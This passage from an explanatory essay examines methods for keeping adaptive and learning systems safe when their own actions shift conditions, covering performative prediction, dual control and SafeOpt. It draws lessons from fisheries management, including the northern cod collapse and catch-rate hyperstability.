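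If demand exceeds capacity, the program lowers its limit on the predicted risk of an action. Suppose its capacity is 2 units and it forecasts a change of 3, a ratio of 1.5. If the normal limit is 0.20 and falls by 0.02 for every 0.1 by which the ratio exceeds 1, the new limit is 0.10. The program could normally pull into a gap with a predicted risk of 0.15, but now it has to choose the least risky action within the new limit. If no action meets the limit, it uses a cautious fallback. Another version reduces the reward for risky actions during training, instead of filtering them out, so that the program learns to avoid them.

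Tomashevskiy tested each of these versions ten times on a simulated motorway merge. The traffic switched between patterns that differed in density, speed, aggressiveness and how noisy the program's observations were. In the 1,000 steps after a switch, 6.9% of steps were unsafe without any protection and 4.4% with both the filter and the adjusted reward. The filter alone did best in the worst spell of each run, at 3.4% against 8.4% without protection. It also did best in a later period after each switch, at 3.1% against 7.0%.

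These reductions are sizeable, but the test provides little evidence about recovery. The traffic had a 50% chance of switching at every step, so the 1,000 steps after one switch contained about 500 more. Random switching at that pace is also hard to forecast, and the experiment did not include an equally cautious filter that ignored the forecast. Some or all of the benefit may therefore have come from general caution. The paper also does not fully report how well the program drove, so it is unclear how much that caution impaired its driving.

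The estimate of capacity has a weakness too, because it uses only the changes after which the program recovered. If the program recovered from only half of all changes of size 2, the successes would still count towards a capacity of 2, without the failures counting against it.

The theoretical guarantee is also narrow. If the program's risk estimates rank the actions correctly, replacing an action with a less risky one lowers the predicted risk of that step, but it does not limit the total harm.

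In the simulation, the traffic patterns switched regardless of what the car did. A forecast could include other drivers' reactions if those reactions followed a pattern in past data. But a car that tightens its risk limit drives differently, and other drivers may respond in ways the forecast does not cover.

### Preparing for a wrong model of the reaction

Developers can also try to model the world's reaction. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a common procedure in which the developer deploys a range of exploratory models, records the data each produces, fits a model of the reaction to those data, and chooses the system that does best under the fitted model. If the fitted model is wrong, the choice may be poor.

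In *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, Xue and Sun (2024) choose the system with the lowest worst-case average loss across all reactions within a set distance of the assumed one. If the true reaction lies within that distance, the system's average loss will be no higher than the calculated worst case.

They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how likely each case is under the two distributions. By the standard formula, a distance of 0.01 allows a predicted harm rate of 5% to rise to 8.4%, and a predicted rate of 0.1% to rise to 0.8%. As with the simpler bound, the rarer harm can grow by a much larger factor. The divergence also becomes infinite if something happens that the assumed model gives zero probability, such as a new kind of scam, so no finite distance is large enough to cover it.

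In an experiment with credit records, Xue and Sun assumed a reaction strength of 0.5 and tried true strengths from 0 to 1. When the true strength could be far from 0.5, preparing for moderate errors in the assumption gave a lower worst-case loss than trusting it. Preparing for very large errors made the system too conservative and gave a higher loss than trusting the assumption. Xue and Sun acknowledge that it is hard to choose in advance how large an error to prepare for, and suggest checking the system against a list of plausible reactions or a small sample from the real setting.

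### What the developer has to know beforehand

| Method | Change covered | Knowledge needed beforehand | Harm allowed during adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Performative Risk Control* | Reaction to a threshold | An upper bound on sensitivity, and a setting that does no harm | Stays within the limit in every round, with a chosen probability |
| *Who Moved My Distribution?* | Reaction of other agents to a safety margin | That the reaction is smooth and weak enough for the loop to converge | No limit until the margin is stable |
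| Tomashevskiy | Forecast change, tested on outside change | A forecast, a record of past recoveries, and a risk estimate for each action | Aims to reduce harm but sets no overall limit |
| Xue and Sun | Reaction that differs from the assumed model | A model of the reaction and a limit on its error | Average loss stays below a calculated worst case if the true reaction is within that limit |

Only *Performative Risk Control* guarantees that harm stays below a chosen limit throughout the adjustment, and this guarantee requires an upper bound on the sensitivity. Each of the other methods needs its own bound, model or forecast. Where would a developer get this knowledge?

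Some of the information needed to bound the sensitivity can come from existing records. In a lending example from Mahrous and Di Pietro, the sensitivity is at most the effect of receiving a loan on a borrower's chance of default, multiplied by the greatest concentration of applicants at any point on the score scale. Suppose a loan changes the chance of default by at most ten percentage points, and no band of scores 0.01 wide contains more than 3% of applicants. The concentration is then at most 0.03 / 0.01 = 3, and the sensitivity is at most 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The lender can calculate the concentration from old applications. To estimate the effect of a loan, it has to compare similar people who did and didn't get one, and old records may not contain a fair comparison.

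Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend estimating the sensitivity from pilot deployments, and limiting the predictor's influence on decisions if the estimate is 1 or more. But sensitivity is a maximum over all possible settings, and a pilot tries only a few of them. Default rates might hardly change between cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.12 but jump between 0.12 and 0.14. A pilot can therefore give a lower bound on the sensitivity, but an upper bound requires a further assumption about the untried settings. To check that assumption, the developer would have to try more of those settings on real people before knowing whether they are safe.

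## Can a learner find the safe limit without crossing it?

A learner can sometimes find a safe limit without crossing it, but only if danger builds up gradually and leaves enough time to turn back. Some algorithms can then explore with a high probability of never making an unsafe trial. Fisheries managers seldom have these conditions. In 1993, three scientists argued that nobody learns how much fishing a stock can bear without overfishing it first. Their claim is too strong as a general rule, but it describes much of the history of fishing.

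### Steering and probing

In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described the underlying problem and called it dual control. As *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) explains, a controller that doesn't fully understand a process has to steer it towards a goal and also probe it by acting differently from the controller's current best guess, to learn how the process responds.

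Controlling a system can conflict with learning about it. Suppose an operator has to keep a tank at 50 °C with a heater of unknown power. If the tank is already at 50 °C and stays there, the operator has no reason to adjust the heater and learns nothing about it. A short burst of heat would reveal the heater's power but make the tank too hot for a while. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) makes the general point that nobody can study the effect of a control without using it. Likewise, nobody can study how the world reacts to an AI system without using the system.

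An ordinary adaptive controller learns from the observations it already has. As *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains, dual control also considers future observations, so an action can be worth taking for the information it will provide.

Caution alone can make the problem worse. In a simple case, a controller wants to move a system by an amount *w*. It estimates that each unit of control moves the system by *b*, and the variance of that estimate is *p*. A cautious controller then applies

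*u* = *bw* / (*b*² + *p*).

With *b* = 1 and *w* = 10, it applies 10 units if it is certain of *b*, 5 if *p* is 1, and 2 if *p* is 4. Smaller actions provide less information about *b*. If *b* also drifts over time, the uncertainty grows and the next action is even smaller. *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2023), a set of lecture slides from DTU Compute at the Technical University of Denmark, calls this the "turn-off phenomenon".

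Rantzer's controller avoids the trap by adding a random element to its actions until it has enough data, after which it acts on its best estimate. In a simulation of an unstable system, it did nothing for three steps because exploring was not yet worthwhile. At the fourth step it randomised its action once and quickly learned the effect of its control. The proof assumes that the engineer knows how the system moves when left alone and has limits on how strong the control can be.

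*Adaptive Dual Control Methods* (Wittenmark, 1995) notes that the ideal balance between steering and probing is easy to define but hard to calculate. The controller has to consider every action, everything it might then observe, and how each observation would change its later actions. Walters and Hilborn applied the idea to fishing in 1975 and found that a model with just two uncertain parameters would need about 100 million calculations at every time step. *Reinforcement Twinning via Twin-Calibrated Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026) reports that exact solutions are still practical only for relatively small problems.

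### Trial and error, passive adaptation and active adaptation

Walters and Holling distinguish three ways for managers to learn from their own decisions. In trial and error, early choices are haphazard, and managers keep whatever seems to work. In passive adaptation, they fit one best model to the data, act as if it were correct, and refit it as new data come in. In active adaptation, they keep several models that fit the data and weigh the short-term results of each policy against the long-term value of finding out which model is right. The repeated retraining described earlier is a form of passive adaptation.

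Walters and Holling object to passive adaptation because it tends to mix up the effects of management with those of the environment. It can also miss a better policy when the right and wrong models predict the same results under the current policy.

Wading bird numbers in the Florida Everglades had fallen drastically, and by the early 1980s most experts blamed habitat loss and changes in the seasonal flow of water. In 1985 managers adopted a plan to release water in a more natural pattern. But the birds might have left for better nesting sites in the Carolinas, or they might have depended on marshes at the edge of the Everglades that farms and towns had since drained. In either case the birds would not recover under the plan, and managers would not learn why by monitoring the area that received the water. Under active planning, managers would have started from all three explanations and might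 have chosen a different experiment over a different area.

### Two models that fit the same fishery

A common model of a fish stock puts its yearly growth at

*rB*(1 − *B*/*K*).

Here *B* is the size of the stock, *K* is the size at which an unfished stock stops growing, and *r* is the growth rate when the stock is very small. Suppose a fleet has caught 64 units of fish a year for many years, say in thousands of tonnes, and the stock has stayed at 800. Two models fit these records:

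- Model A has *r* = 0.4 and *K* = 1,000, so growth is 0.4 × 800 × (1 − 0.8) = 64.
- Model B has *r* = 0.2 and *K* = 1,333, so growth is 0.2 × 800 × (1 − 0.6) = 64.

Growth peaks at *rK*/4, when the stock is half of *K*. The fishery can therefore sustain a catch of up to 100 a year under model A, but only about 67 under model B.

The fleet now asks to catch 90. Under model A this is safe, and the stock settles near 658. Under model B the catch exceeds the stock's maximum growth, so the stock falls every year until nothing is left.

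| Years at a catch of 90 | Stock under model A | Stock under model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 774 | 774 |
| 2 | 754 | 749 |
| 5 | 715 | 677 |
| 8 | 694 | 607 |
| 12 | 678 | 508 |
| 24 | 662 | 0 |

The models make identical predictions for the first year, but for the second, model A predicts growth of 70 and model B predicts 65. A manager who sees the stock fall from 800 to about 750 in two years could reasonably conclude that it is settling at a new level, which would be correct under model A.

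The difference between the two growth predictions is *B*(800 − *B*)/4,000. It is zero at a stock of 800 and widens only as the stock moves away from that level, so data collected under the policy that has kept the stock steady cannot distinguish the models.

### How the evidence accumulates

Bayesian updating is the standard way to revise the probabilities of competing models. In the form Walters and Holling use, if *p* is the current probability of model A, the new probability is

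*L*_A *p* / (*L*_A *p* + *L*_B (1 − *p*)),

where *L*_A and *L*_B measure how likely the latest observation was under each model.

Suppose the manager starts by giving each model a 50% chance, and estimates each year's growth with a standard error of 20. While the stock stays at 800, both models predict growth of 64. Every observation is equally likely under both, so each model's probability stays at 50% even after a century of data. Natural variation in the stock hardly helps. If the stock drifts to 790, the predictions differ by only 2, so an observation that exactly matches one model raises that model's probability from 50% to 50.1%.

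Suppose the manager raises the catch to 90, model B is true, and the stock grows each year exactly as model B predicts. The probability of model B is 51% after two years, 68% after five and 95% after eight. By then the stock is at 607. The manager can still go back to a catch of 64, and the stock will slowly recover, because its growth at that size is about 66. If model A is true, it takes about 12 years to reach 95% confidence in it.

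With a standard error of 40 instead of 20, the manager needs 14 years to become 95% sure of model B. The stock has then fallen to 452, where it grows by only 60 a year, so going back to a catch of 64 would no longer stop the decline. That would take a deeper cut. An error of 40 is only about 5% of the original stock, whereas Parma, Amarasekare and colleagues (1998), in *What Can Adaptive Management Do for Our Fish, Forests, Food, and Biodiversity?*, report that errors above 30% are not uncommon in estimates of stock size. (Errors in stock size and in yearly growth are not the same thing, so this is only a rough comparison.)

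Small experiments take longer to distinguish between the models. On average, each year's evidence grows with the square of the difference between the models' predictions, so an experiment that creates half the difference takes about four times as long. This helps explain a result that Walters and Holling report from attempts to calculate the best policy for simple fisheries. In any given year, the best choice was either to ignore the uncertainty or to make a fairly dramatic change, because minor experiments reduced the average yield without speeding up learning much.

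### Does someone have to overfish first?

Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters write in *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* (1993) that "sustainable exploitation cannot be achieved without first overexploiting the resource". Part of their argument is that managers need data from different levels of fishing to estimate how much a stock can yield, and a fleet that has only ever expanded provides no data on what happens when fishing is cut back. In 1975, Walters and Hilborn had called it lucky that most fisheries had grown, more or less uncontrolled, to the point of obvious overfishing, because this produced data on a wide range of stock sizes.

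In the two-model fishery, however, the manager can learn by fishing less. If the catch falls from 64 to 38, the stock rises to 826 after a year, and model B then predicts 5.4 units more growth than model A. Whichever model is true, the manager reaches 95% confidence roughly a year sooner than with a catch of 90. The fleet catches 26 fewer units a year, but there is no risk of collapse.

This works because each model ties the whole growth curve to two numbers, so growth in a large stock is enough to predict growth in a small one. Real stocks may not follow such a curve. Young fish might survive well until the stock drops below 600 and then start to die off, and light fishing would never reveal that. Parma and colleagues point out that the only way to learn how a population behaves at low numbers is to reduce it to that level, which rules out the experiment for most endangered species.

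"Overexploiting" can also mean either reversible or irreversible damage. If model B is true, eight years at a catch of 90 is overfishing, but the manager can still reverse it. The cases that Ludwig and colleagues describe are often much worse. Catches of Peruvian anchoveta, for example, fell from 10 million tonnes a year to almost nothing within a few years. Ludwig and colleagues blame such collapses partly on natural variation, which can hide the damage until it is severe and often irreversible, and partly on the political power that comes with profitable catches. They describe Pacific salmon as an exception, since managers let more fish spawn and Alaska later had record catches, although ocean conditions also seem to have helped.

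The claim is therefore more accurate as a description of the past than as a general rule. Ludwig and colleagues themselves advise managers to probe, experiment and prefer reversible actions. Parma and colleagues add that even in the worst case, an experiment should have an acceptably low risk of lasting damage.

### Working outwards from a safe start

Safe exploration in machine learning tries to meet this kind of condition mathematically. A well-known algorithm, SafeOpt, looks for the best setting of a machine or treatment without trying an unsafe one. Researchers have used versions of it to tune robots and deep brain stimulation. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes how SafeOpt works.

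The user supplies at least one setting that is known to be safe, a minimum safety score, and a limit on how steeply the score can change from one setting to the next (a Lipschitz constant). Suppose the score must be at least 4 and can change by at most 2 per unit on a dial. The algorithm tests the dial at 0 and finds a score of at least 10, even after allowing for measurement error. Every setting up to 3 must then be safe, because 10 − 2 × 3 = 4. It tests 3, finds a score of at least 7, and extends the safe range by another 1.5 units. The steps get shorter as the score approaches the minimum, so the algorithm approaches the limit from the safe side. At each step, it looks at the safe settings that might be the best or might help extend the range, and tests the one whose score is most uncertain.

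*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) presents an algorithm for tuning robots under several safety constraints at once. It proves that no trial in the whole run will be unsafe, with a probability the user chooses, such as 95%. But the algorithm finds only the best setting it can reach safely, so it misses any better one that lies beyond a stretch of unsafe settings.

This is a counterexample to the claim that a learner always has to cross a limit to find it, but it depends on the smoothness assumption. If the score in the example could fall by 4 per unit instead of 2, it might be −2 at a setting of 3, making the algorithm's first step outwards unsafe. SafeOpt also needs the user to set an upper bound on how irregular the whole curve can be, measured by its RKHS norm. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) explains that the algorithm may try unsafe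 settings if this bound is too low, and may stop exploring early if it is much too high.

All the SafeOpt implementations that Fiedler and colleagues knew of used a rule of thumb for the margin of error instead of the calculation that the proof requires. When they ran SafeOpt with one such rule 10,000 times on a simulated problem, 2,862 of the runs included an unsafe trial. They developed a version that doesn't need a limit on the RKHS norm to stay safe, but it still needs the limit on steepness. They point out that users can't safely estimate that limit by experiment, because the experiments would already have to be safe.

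SafeOpt also assumes that each setting's safety score never changes, and in its standard form it never removes a setting from its list of safe ones. If scammers learn to exploit a filter threshold that passed its test last month, the threshold stays on the list. Constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises reward while keeping expected harm within a limit, often relies on similar assumptions, as in Wendl and colleagues' algorithm.

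### When each test uses up the safety margin

Some tests leave less room for the next one, unlike in SafeOpt, where turning the dial to 3 doesn't make it more dangerous to turn it to 3 again. In *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, Saligrama (2026) studies a machine that is either healthy or worn. The controller chooses a command *u* in each round and earns a reward of *u*. If the machine is worn, each command also uses up θ*u*² of a limited heat allowance, where θ measures the wear. A sensor shows θ*u* plus random noise, so stronger commands reveal more about the machine.

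Suppose θ is 1 for a worn machine and 0 for a healthy one, the heat allowance is 4, and the noise has a variance of 1. While the controller still protects a possibly worn machine, its squared commands can add up to at most 4. By Saligrama's formula, it can collect at most 4/2 = 2 units of evidence, measured as a natural logarithm, or odds of about 7 to 1. If the machine must run for 100 rounds with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of overheating, the controller needs about 9.2 units. Using smaller commands over more rounds does not help, because halving a command divides both its heat and the evidence it provides by four.

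The controller therefore has to treat the machine as worn. Over 100 rounds, it can guarantee a total reward of at most 20. A controller that knew the machine was healthy could earn 100 with commands of up to 1.

Saligrama uses the term "commitment" for the first action that leaves no safe way to continue if the more dangerous model is true. The controller needs evidence about which model is true before it takes that action, because anything the action reveals comes too late. The controller can do better if it can repeat a safe and informative test, returning to the same starting position each time. In a braking example, the hardest braking is both safe and informative, and the controller's average loss compared with one that knows the true conditions shrinks towards zero over time.

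Fisheries lie in between. A stock can regrow after a few years of heavy fishing, so managers can repeat a mild experiment. In the two-model fishery, if model B is true, managers can keep the catch at 90 for about 11 years before cutting it back to 64 is no longer enough for the stock to recover.

### Fraser River salmon

Walters and Hilborn worked out a real proposal for sockeye salmon in the Fraser River in British Columbia. Parts of this population have a very large run every fourth year, and the proposal concerned the years in between. Managers were letting about a million fish escape the nets to spawn in each of those years, apparently because they thought more would overcrowd the spawning grounds.

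Two curves fitted the data from 1939 to 1973 about equally well. In one, crowding lowered the number of young once more than about 2 million fish spawned. In the other, the number of young levelled off instead of falling, at a higher level than in any of those years. Walters and Hilborn compared the current policy with three experiments. To decide how long each experiment should last, they played a game. One of them secretly chose a curve and simulated the results, and the other acted as manager and said when he was sure which curve it was.

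The table gives the total future catch they expected, in millions of fish, with later catches counting for less.

| Fish allowed to spawn | Duration | Catch if crowding matters | Catch if production levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Indefinitely | 77.2 | 92.4 |
| 1.5 million | 15 years | 77.8 | 108.2 |
| 2 million | 5 years | 75.4 | 110.9 |
| 3 million | 3 years | 71.7 | 110.6 |

The mildest experiment was better than the current policy under either curve. If managers thought there was a 70% chance that crowding mattered, the experiment's expected catch was 86.9 million, compared with 81.8 million under the current policy. These figures depend on the two curves and on one player's judgment of when he was sure. But the experiment meant catching fewer fish, so its main risk was lost income. The result does not refute Ludwig and colleagues, because fishing had already greatly reduced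 the stock by then.

Government biologists suggested letting more fish spawn at only one or a few sites, as a cheaper test. Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, recalls why he and Hilborn thought this would mislead. Many old spawning sites in the river system were empty. If the whole population grew, crowded fish might spread out and recolonise them, but a small pilot would not produce enough fish for that. The pilot could therefore fail even if the full policy would succeed.

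The evidence for recolonisation came from pink salmon in the same river. Early in the twentieth century, a landslide almost eliminated them from the upper river system. In the early 1950s, a few thousand appeared in one upriver tributary, and by the late 1980s several million were returning to the upper tributaries. This makes recolonisation by sockeye plausible, but pink salmon are a different species, and nobody could know how many more sockeye it would take.

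Pilots are more useful when the test sites are independent. Walters and Holling imagine ten similar lakes and a new policy that would raise the yield by 20% if it works and halve it if it fails. For a single trial with no learning, the policy is worth trying only if the chance of failure is below about 29%. If managers can learn from the results, it is worth trying in all ten lakes when the chance of failure is up to about 45%, and in fewer lakes when the chance is higher. If the same weather affects all the lakes, the best experiment uses fewer of them, because each lake adds less new information.

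### Pacific halibut

For Pacific halibut, the most informative experiment would have been dangerous. Scientists had argued for decades over whether fishing or the environment caused the number of young halibut to rise and fall. Thistle's history of the fishery, *As Free of Fish as a Billiard Ball Is of Hair*, quotes a 1992 judgement by Walters and Hilborn that the two explanations fitted equally well, even though the halibut records were arguably the best fisheries data in the world.

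To tell whether the environment or fishing was responsible, managers would have had to keep fishing heavily while the stock was declining. If it was the environment, the stock should have recovered despite the fishing when conditions improved; otherwise it would have kept falling. Walters thought most objections to experiments were excuses for delay, but he accepted that this experiment would be very costly and risky.

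The experiment would probably have failed in any case. Around 1976 the climate of the north-east Pacific shifted, and the number of young halibut rose sharply. The fishery's statistics did not yet show this in the late 1980s, when scientists were evaluating possible experiments. Parma and colleagues report that ten years later the apparent cycle in the number of young fish had broken down, and the new data contradicted every scenario the scientists had considered plausible. Bayesian updating would not have protected them, because it divides the probability among the models on the list even when all of them are wrong, so managers could have risked the stock and become more confident in a false explanation.

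## Why did closely watched fisheries collapse?

The northern cod stock off Newfoundland and Labrador, in eastern Canada, collapsed in the early 1990s even though scientists were assessing it every year. Boats had taken too many fish, but catch rates stayed high until shortly before the collapse because the remaining cod and the fleet gathered in the same places. Researchers still disagree about how far those catch rates misled managers, and about how much cold water and scarce prey contributed to the collapse.

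### From the record catch to the moratorium

European factory trawlers arrived in the 1960s, when Canada could not yet keep them out. According to Sustainable Fisheries UW, a University of Washington website on fisheries science, catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, roughly three times the yearly average of the 1950s. By 1978 they had fallen to 138,500 tonnes.

In 1977 Canada excluded most foreign boats from waters within 200 miles of its coast. It then subsidised its own fleet, which continued the overfishing, as *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada* (Schijns, Froese and colleagues, 2021) describes. The stock recovered for a while. The number of cod aged three or older grew by about 60% between 1980 and 1985, according to later estimates cited in *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance* (Murphy and Shelton, 1997).

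The first warnings came in 1985 and 1986. Jake Rice, who was then studying the stock for the Canadian government, told Sustainable Fisheries UW that the offshore fishery was booming while the inshore fishery was having some of its worst summers in a generation. By 1990 scientists were more certain that the stock was declining, but they could not explain why. They considered foreign boats, seals and unreported catches in turn.

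Few fisheries were monitored more closely than Canada's northern cod fishery. Government research ships had surveyed the stock with trawls since 1978, and from 1987 observers were on board for at least 90% of the offshore fleet's winter fishing days. Scientists assessed the stock twice in 1989 and three times in 1992. Between 1991 and 1992, their estimate of the fish available to catch dropped by 500,000 tonnes. On 2 July 1992 the government closed the fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work. The government expected the moratorium to last two years, but it lasted 32, although small inshore fisheries continued in most of those years.

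### How catch rates can hide a decline

Fisheries scientists often describe the link between catch rate and stock size with the formula

catch rate = *a* × biomass^*b*.

Biomass is the total weight of fish in the stock, and *a* depends on the boats and their gear. If *b* is 1, the catch rate is proportional to the stock, so half the fish means half the catch per hour. If *b* is between 0 and 1, the catch rate falls more slowly than the stock, which is called hyperstability. For example, if *b* is 0.5, the catch rate is proportional to the square root of the biomass, so when the stock falls by 75%, to a quarter of its original size, the catch rate falls by only 50%.

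The error grows as the stock shrinks. Suppose managers assume that *b* is 1 and set each year's quota at 20% of the stock they infer from the catch rate. The table shows what happens if *b* is really 0.5.

| Stock left | Catch rate, compared with the start | Quota, as a share of the original stock | Share of the remaining fish that the quota allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 71% | 14% | 28% |
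| 25% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 10% | 32% | 6% | 63% |
| 4% | 20% | 4% | 100% |

These managers cut the quota at every step and probably believe they are being careful. But the share of the stock that boats are allowed to take has doubled by the time a quarter of the fish are left, and eventually the quota covers every remaining fish.

Catch rates could stay high as the stock declined because skippers look for dense groups of fish, and cod kept forming them. Hutchings (1996), in *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, sorted the government's research trawls by the weight of cod in each. Between 1981 and 1992, the share of trawls with less than 100 kg rose from 76% to 97%, and the share with 100 to 500 kg fell from 22% to 2%. But the share with more than 500 kg stayed at about 1.5% until 1992, and then dropped to zero. Hutchings proposes that a small number of dense groups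 draw in fish from the less dense areas around them. A trawler can keep fishing such a group at a good catch rate while the surrounding water empties.

Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, measured the same trend with the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. The index is zero if the fish are spread evenly over the survey area and approaches 1 as they crowd into a small part of it. It began to rise well before 1991. Myers and Cadigan point out that crowding makes fish easier to catch, so boats can kill a larger share of the stock without spending more time fishing.

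*Hyperaggregation of fish and fisheries* (Rose and Kulka, 1999) describes an extreme case in the Bonavista corridor, the southern route by which northern cod migrate across the continental shelf. *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* (Rose, deYoung and colleagues, 2000) describes the records for this area. Observers on trawlers noted the place, length and catch of 65,702 hauls made between January and July from 1981 to 1992, and the researchers adjusted the catches for differences in vessel, gear and month. Research ships also searched the corridor every year with echo sounders and trawled to check that the echoes came from cod. From 1990 the researchers calibrated the echo sounders so that they could convert the echoes into numbers of fish.

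The corridor held more than 450,000 tonnes of cod in 1990 and less than 25,000 tonnes in 1993. Catch rates there had kept rising after 1989. Cod were disappearing further north, but in the corridor they were up to four times as dense as in the 1980s, and the trawlers fished there. A skipper who judged the stock by these catch rates would have thought it was growing.

### Did catch rates cause the collapse?

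Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that reliance on commercial catch rates was one of two main reasons for the overfishing between 1977 and 1991. They said the stock appeared to triple from 1978 to 1988 in the commercial data but changed little in research surveys. Carl Walters and Jean-Jacques Maguire made a similar case in 1996, using a value of *b* between 0.4 and 0.5. They thought assessment errors did damage through optimistic long-term forecasts, which encouraged people to build too many boats, and optimistic yearly estimates, which led to quotas that were too high.

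Murphy and Shelton worked for Fisheries and Oceans Canada, the department that had made the estimates, and they dispute much of this. Their argument depends on how the department used catch rates. Once all the cod born in a given year have died, scientists can estimate how many there were by adding up the catches at each age and allowing for natural deaths. For cod that are still alive, they need another sign of how many remain. In the early 1980s, the department relied mainly on catch rates. From 1986 it generally used research surveys as well, and in a new model introduced in 1988 the surveys had about seven times as much weight.

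Research surveys could also mislead. The 1986 survey suggested a sudden jump in the number of cod, which inflated the next year's assessment. Catch rates changed little that year, and later estimates agree with them. Surveys also found many young cod born in 1986 and 1987, but these fish had largely disappeared by the time they were five or six.

Murphy and Shelton found no sign of a curve with *b* around 0.5. In their analysis, the relationship between catch rate and stock changed when the Canadian fleet replaced the foreign one. It was then close to proportional until 1988. After that, catch rates rose while the stock fell, and they accept that this contributed to the overestimates just before the moratorium. But catch rates dropped sharply in 1991, a year before the fishery closed.

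If the pattern was as described, it was harder to correct for than ordinary hyperstability. Managers who know that *b* is 0.5 can square the catch rate to recover the true trend, but they can't correct for a relationship that holds for ten years and then fails, because the earlier data contain no sign of the failure.

*Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?* (Shelton, 2005) re-estimated the past stock from research surveys alone and compared the results with estimates that also used catch rates. Using catch rates had led to overestimates in some years, but Shelton found no evidence that the assumed relationship between catch rate and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. So relying on catch rates probably made the last few years before the moratorium worse, but the case that it caused the collapse is weak.

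The argument also concerned government scientists' integrity. Murphy and Shelton reject what they read as a suggestion by Hutchings and Myers that these scientists had fitted the data to official hopes of rapid growth. In *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries* (2022), nearly three decades after the 1994 paper, Hutchings still thought the affair raised "troubling questions" about political influence on scientific advice.

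### Overfishing, cold water and scarce prey

Scientists also disagree about what killed the cod. The sudden drop in the 1992 estimate led some to suspect that the very cold winter of 1991 had killed huge numbers of them. Myers and Cadigan tested this idea with catch records and research surveys. Fisheries scientists express deaths as a rate, where a rate of *M* leaves a fraction e^−*M* of the fish alive after a year. They usually assume a rate of 0.2 for natural deaths, at which 82% survive. In Myers and Cadigan's analysis, the standard statistical method added 2.41 to the natural rate for 1991, which means only about 7% of the cod would have survived the year even without any fishing.

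The standard method treats the survey's error for each age group as independent. But if a ship's net works unusually well one year, cod of every age look more numerous than they are. An analyst who treats ten age groups as independent evidence then counts one mistake ten times. Once Myers and Cadigan allowed for shared errors, the estimated extra death rate fell to 0.31, with a standard error of 0.43, which is indistinguishable from zero. The death rate from fishing was above 1 for older cod in both 1989 and 1990. On its own, a rate of 1 removes 63% of the fish in a year.

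When they added data from 1993, they did find signs of more natural deaths after 1991, but the model fitted those data so badly that they did not trust the result. They concluded that fishing was heavy enough to cause a collapse even if natural deaths had increased.

Other comparisons point to fishing. In *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman looked at six Canadian cod populations that had collapsed by 1993. They found no drop in the number of young fish that should have grown into the spawning stock at the time of the collapse, and their data would almost certainly have revealed a drop of 20%. In *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic*, the same researchers examined 20 cod stocks and found that fishing had killed a very large share of the fish in the years before each collapse. Hutchings concluded in 1996 that excessive fishing was the only significant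 cause of the northern cod collapse.

Rose and colleagues agree that decades of overfishing had severely reduced the stock, but they think environmental changes contributed to its collapse. Water temperatures around 1990 were among the lowest on record, and capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, declined and moved south. They say the cod moved south too, which brought them within reach of more boats. Hutchings and Myers thought that the cod had not moved, and that boats had fished out the northern groups before the southern ones.

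If northern cod had moved south, southern catches should contain fish with northern features, and in the early 1990s they did. These cod produced more of the natural antifreeze that protects fish in icy water, had more vertebrae, as northern cod do, and were smaller for their age. The distribution of cod also changed where nobody was fishing. Cold water could perhaps explain the slower growth and extra antifreeze, but it is hard to see how local overfishing alone could have raised the density of cod in the south.

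The Canadian government's current view includes both fishing and natural deaths as causes. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) gives estimates back to 1954. Fishing killed more adult cod than natural causes did for most of the time from the 1950s to the 1980s. The natural death rate then rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992 to 1994, a rate at which only 8% of adults survive a year. Myers and Cadigan could not find such mass death in the data up to 1992, but the department dates it slightly later. Models like this one tend to count unexplained deaths as natural, so unreported catches could account for part of the peak, even though the department makes some allowance for them.

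Nobody can settle the question with a comparison group, because there was no unfished stock of northern cod. But the disagreement matters less for managers than it may seem, because a catch that a stock can support in warm years with plenty of capelin may be far too large in cold years without them. Managers have to set the quota before they know which kind of year is coming.

### Peruvian anchoveta and the ratchet effect

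The anchoveta, a small fish that lives off Peru, shows the same difficulty on a larger scale. It became a major source of fish meal for cattle after the Pacific sardine fishery collapsed. Scientists studied the stock closely both before and after its sudden collapse. Ludwig and colleagues report that in 1993 scientists still disagreed about how much of the collapse was due to fishing and how much to El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts the anchoveta's food supply.

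A similar argument had taken place earlier over the sardine fishery. Californian government scientists warned that catches could not grow without limit and recommended a yearly quota. The industry opposed the quota and found other scientists who would say it was virtually impossible to overfish such a species.

Ludwig and colleagues describe a "ratchet effect" that makes this kind of resistance likely. A run of good years encourages people to invest in boats and processing plants. When fish numbers return to normal, these people have debts and jobs to protect, so they ask the government for help and usually get subsidies, which keep the extra boats fishing. There is no comparable pressure to limit investment in the good years.

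Suppose a stock can normally support a catch of 100 units a year, and the fleet is the right size for that. Good conditions allow 130 for a few years, and the fleet grows by 30%. When conditions return to normal, the fleet can cover its costs only by catching 130, which is 30% more than the stock can support. If subsidies keep all the boats in business, the fleet will still be 30% larger when the next run of good years begins. The swing in fish numbers would have done less harm if the fleet had shrunk as easily as it grew.

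This also makes hyperstability more dangerous, because it delays the warning. Managers who could sometimes have made a small cut in the catch earlier then need to make a large one, when the industry has the most to lose.

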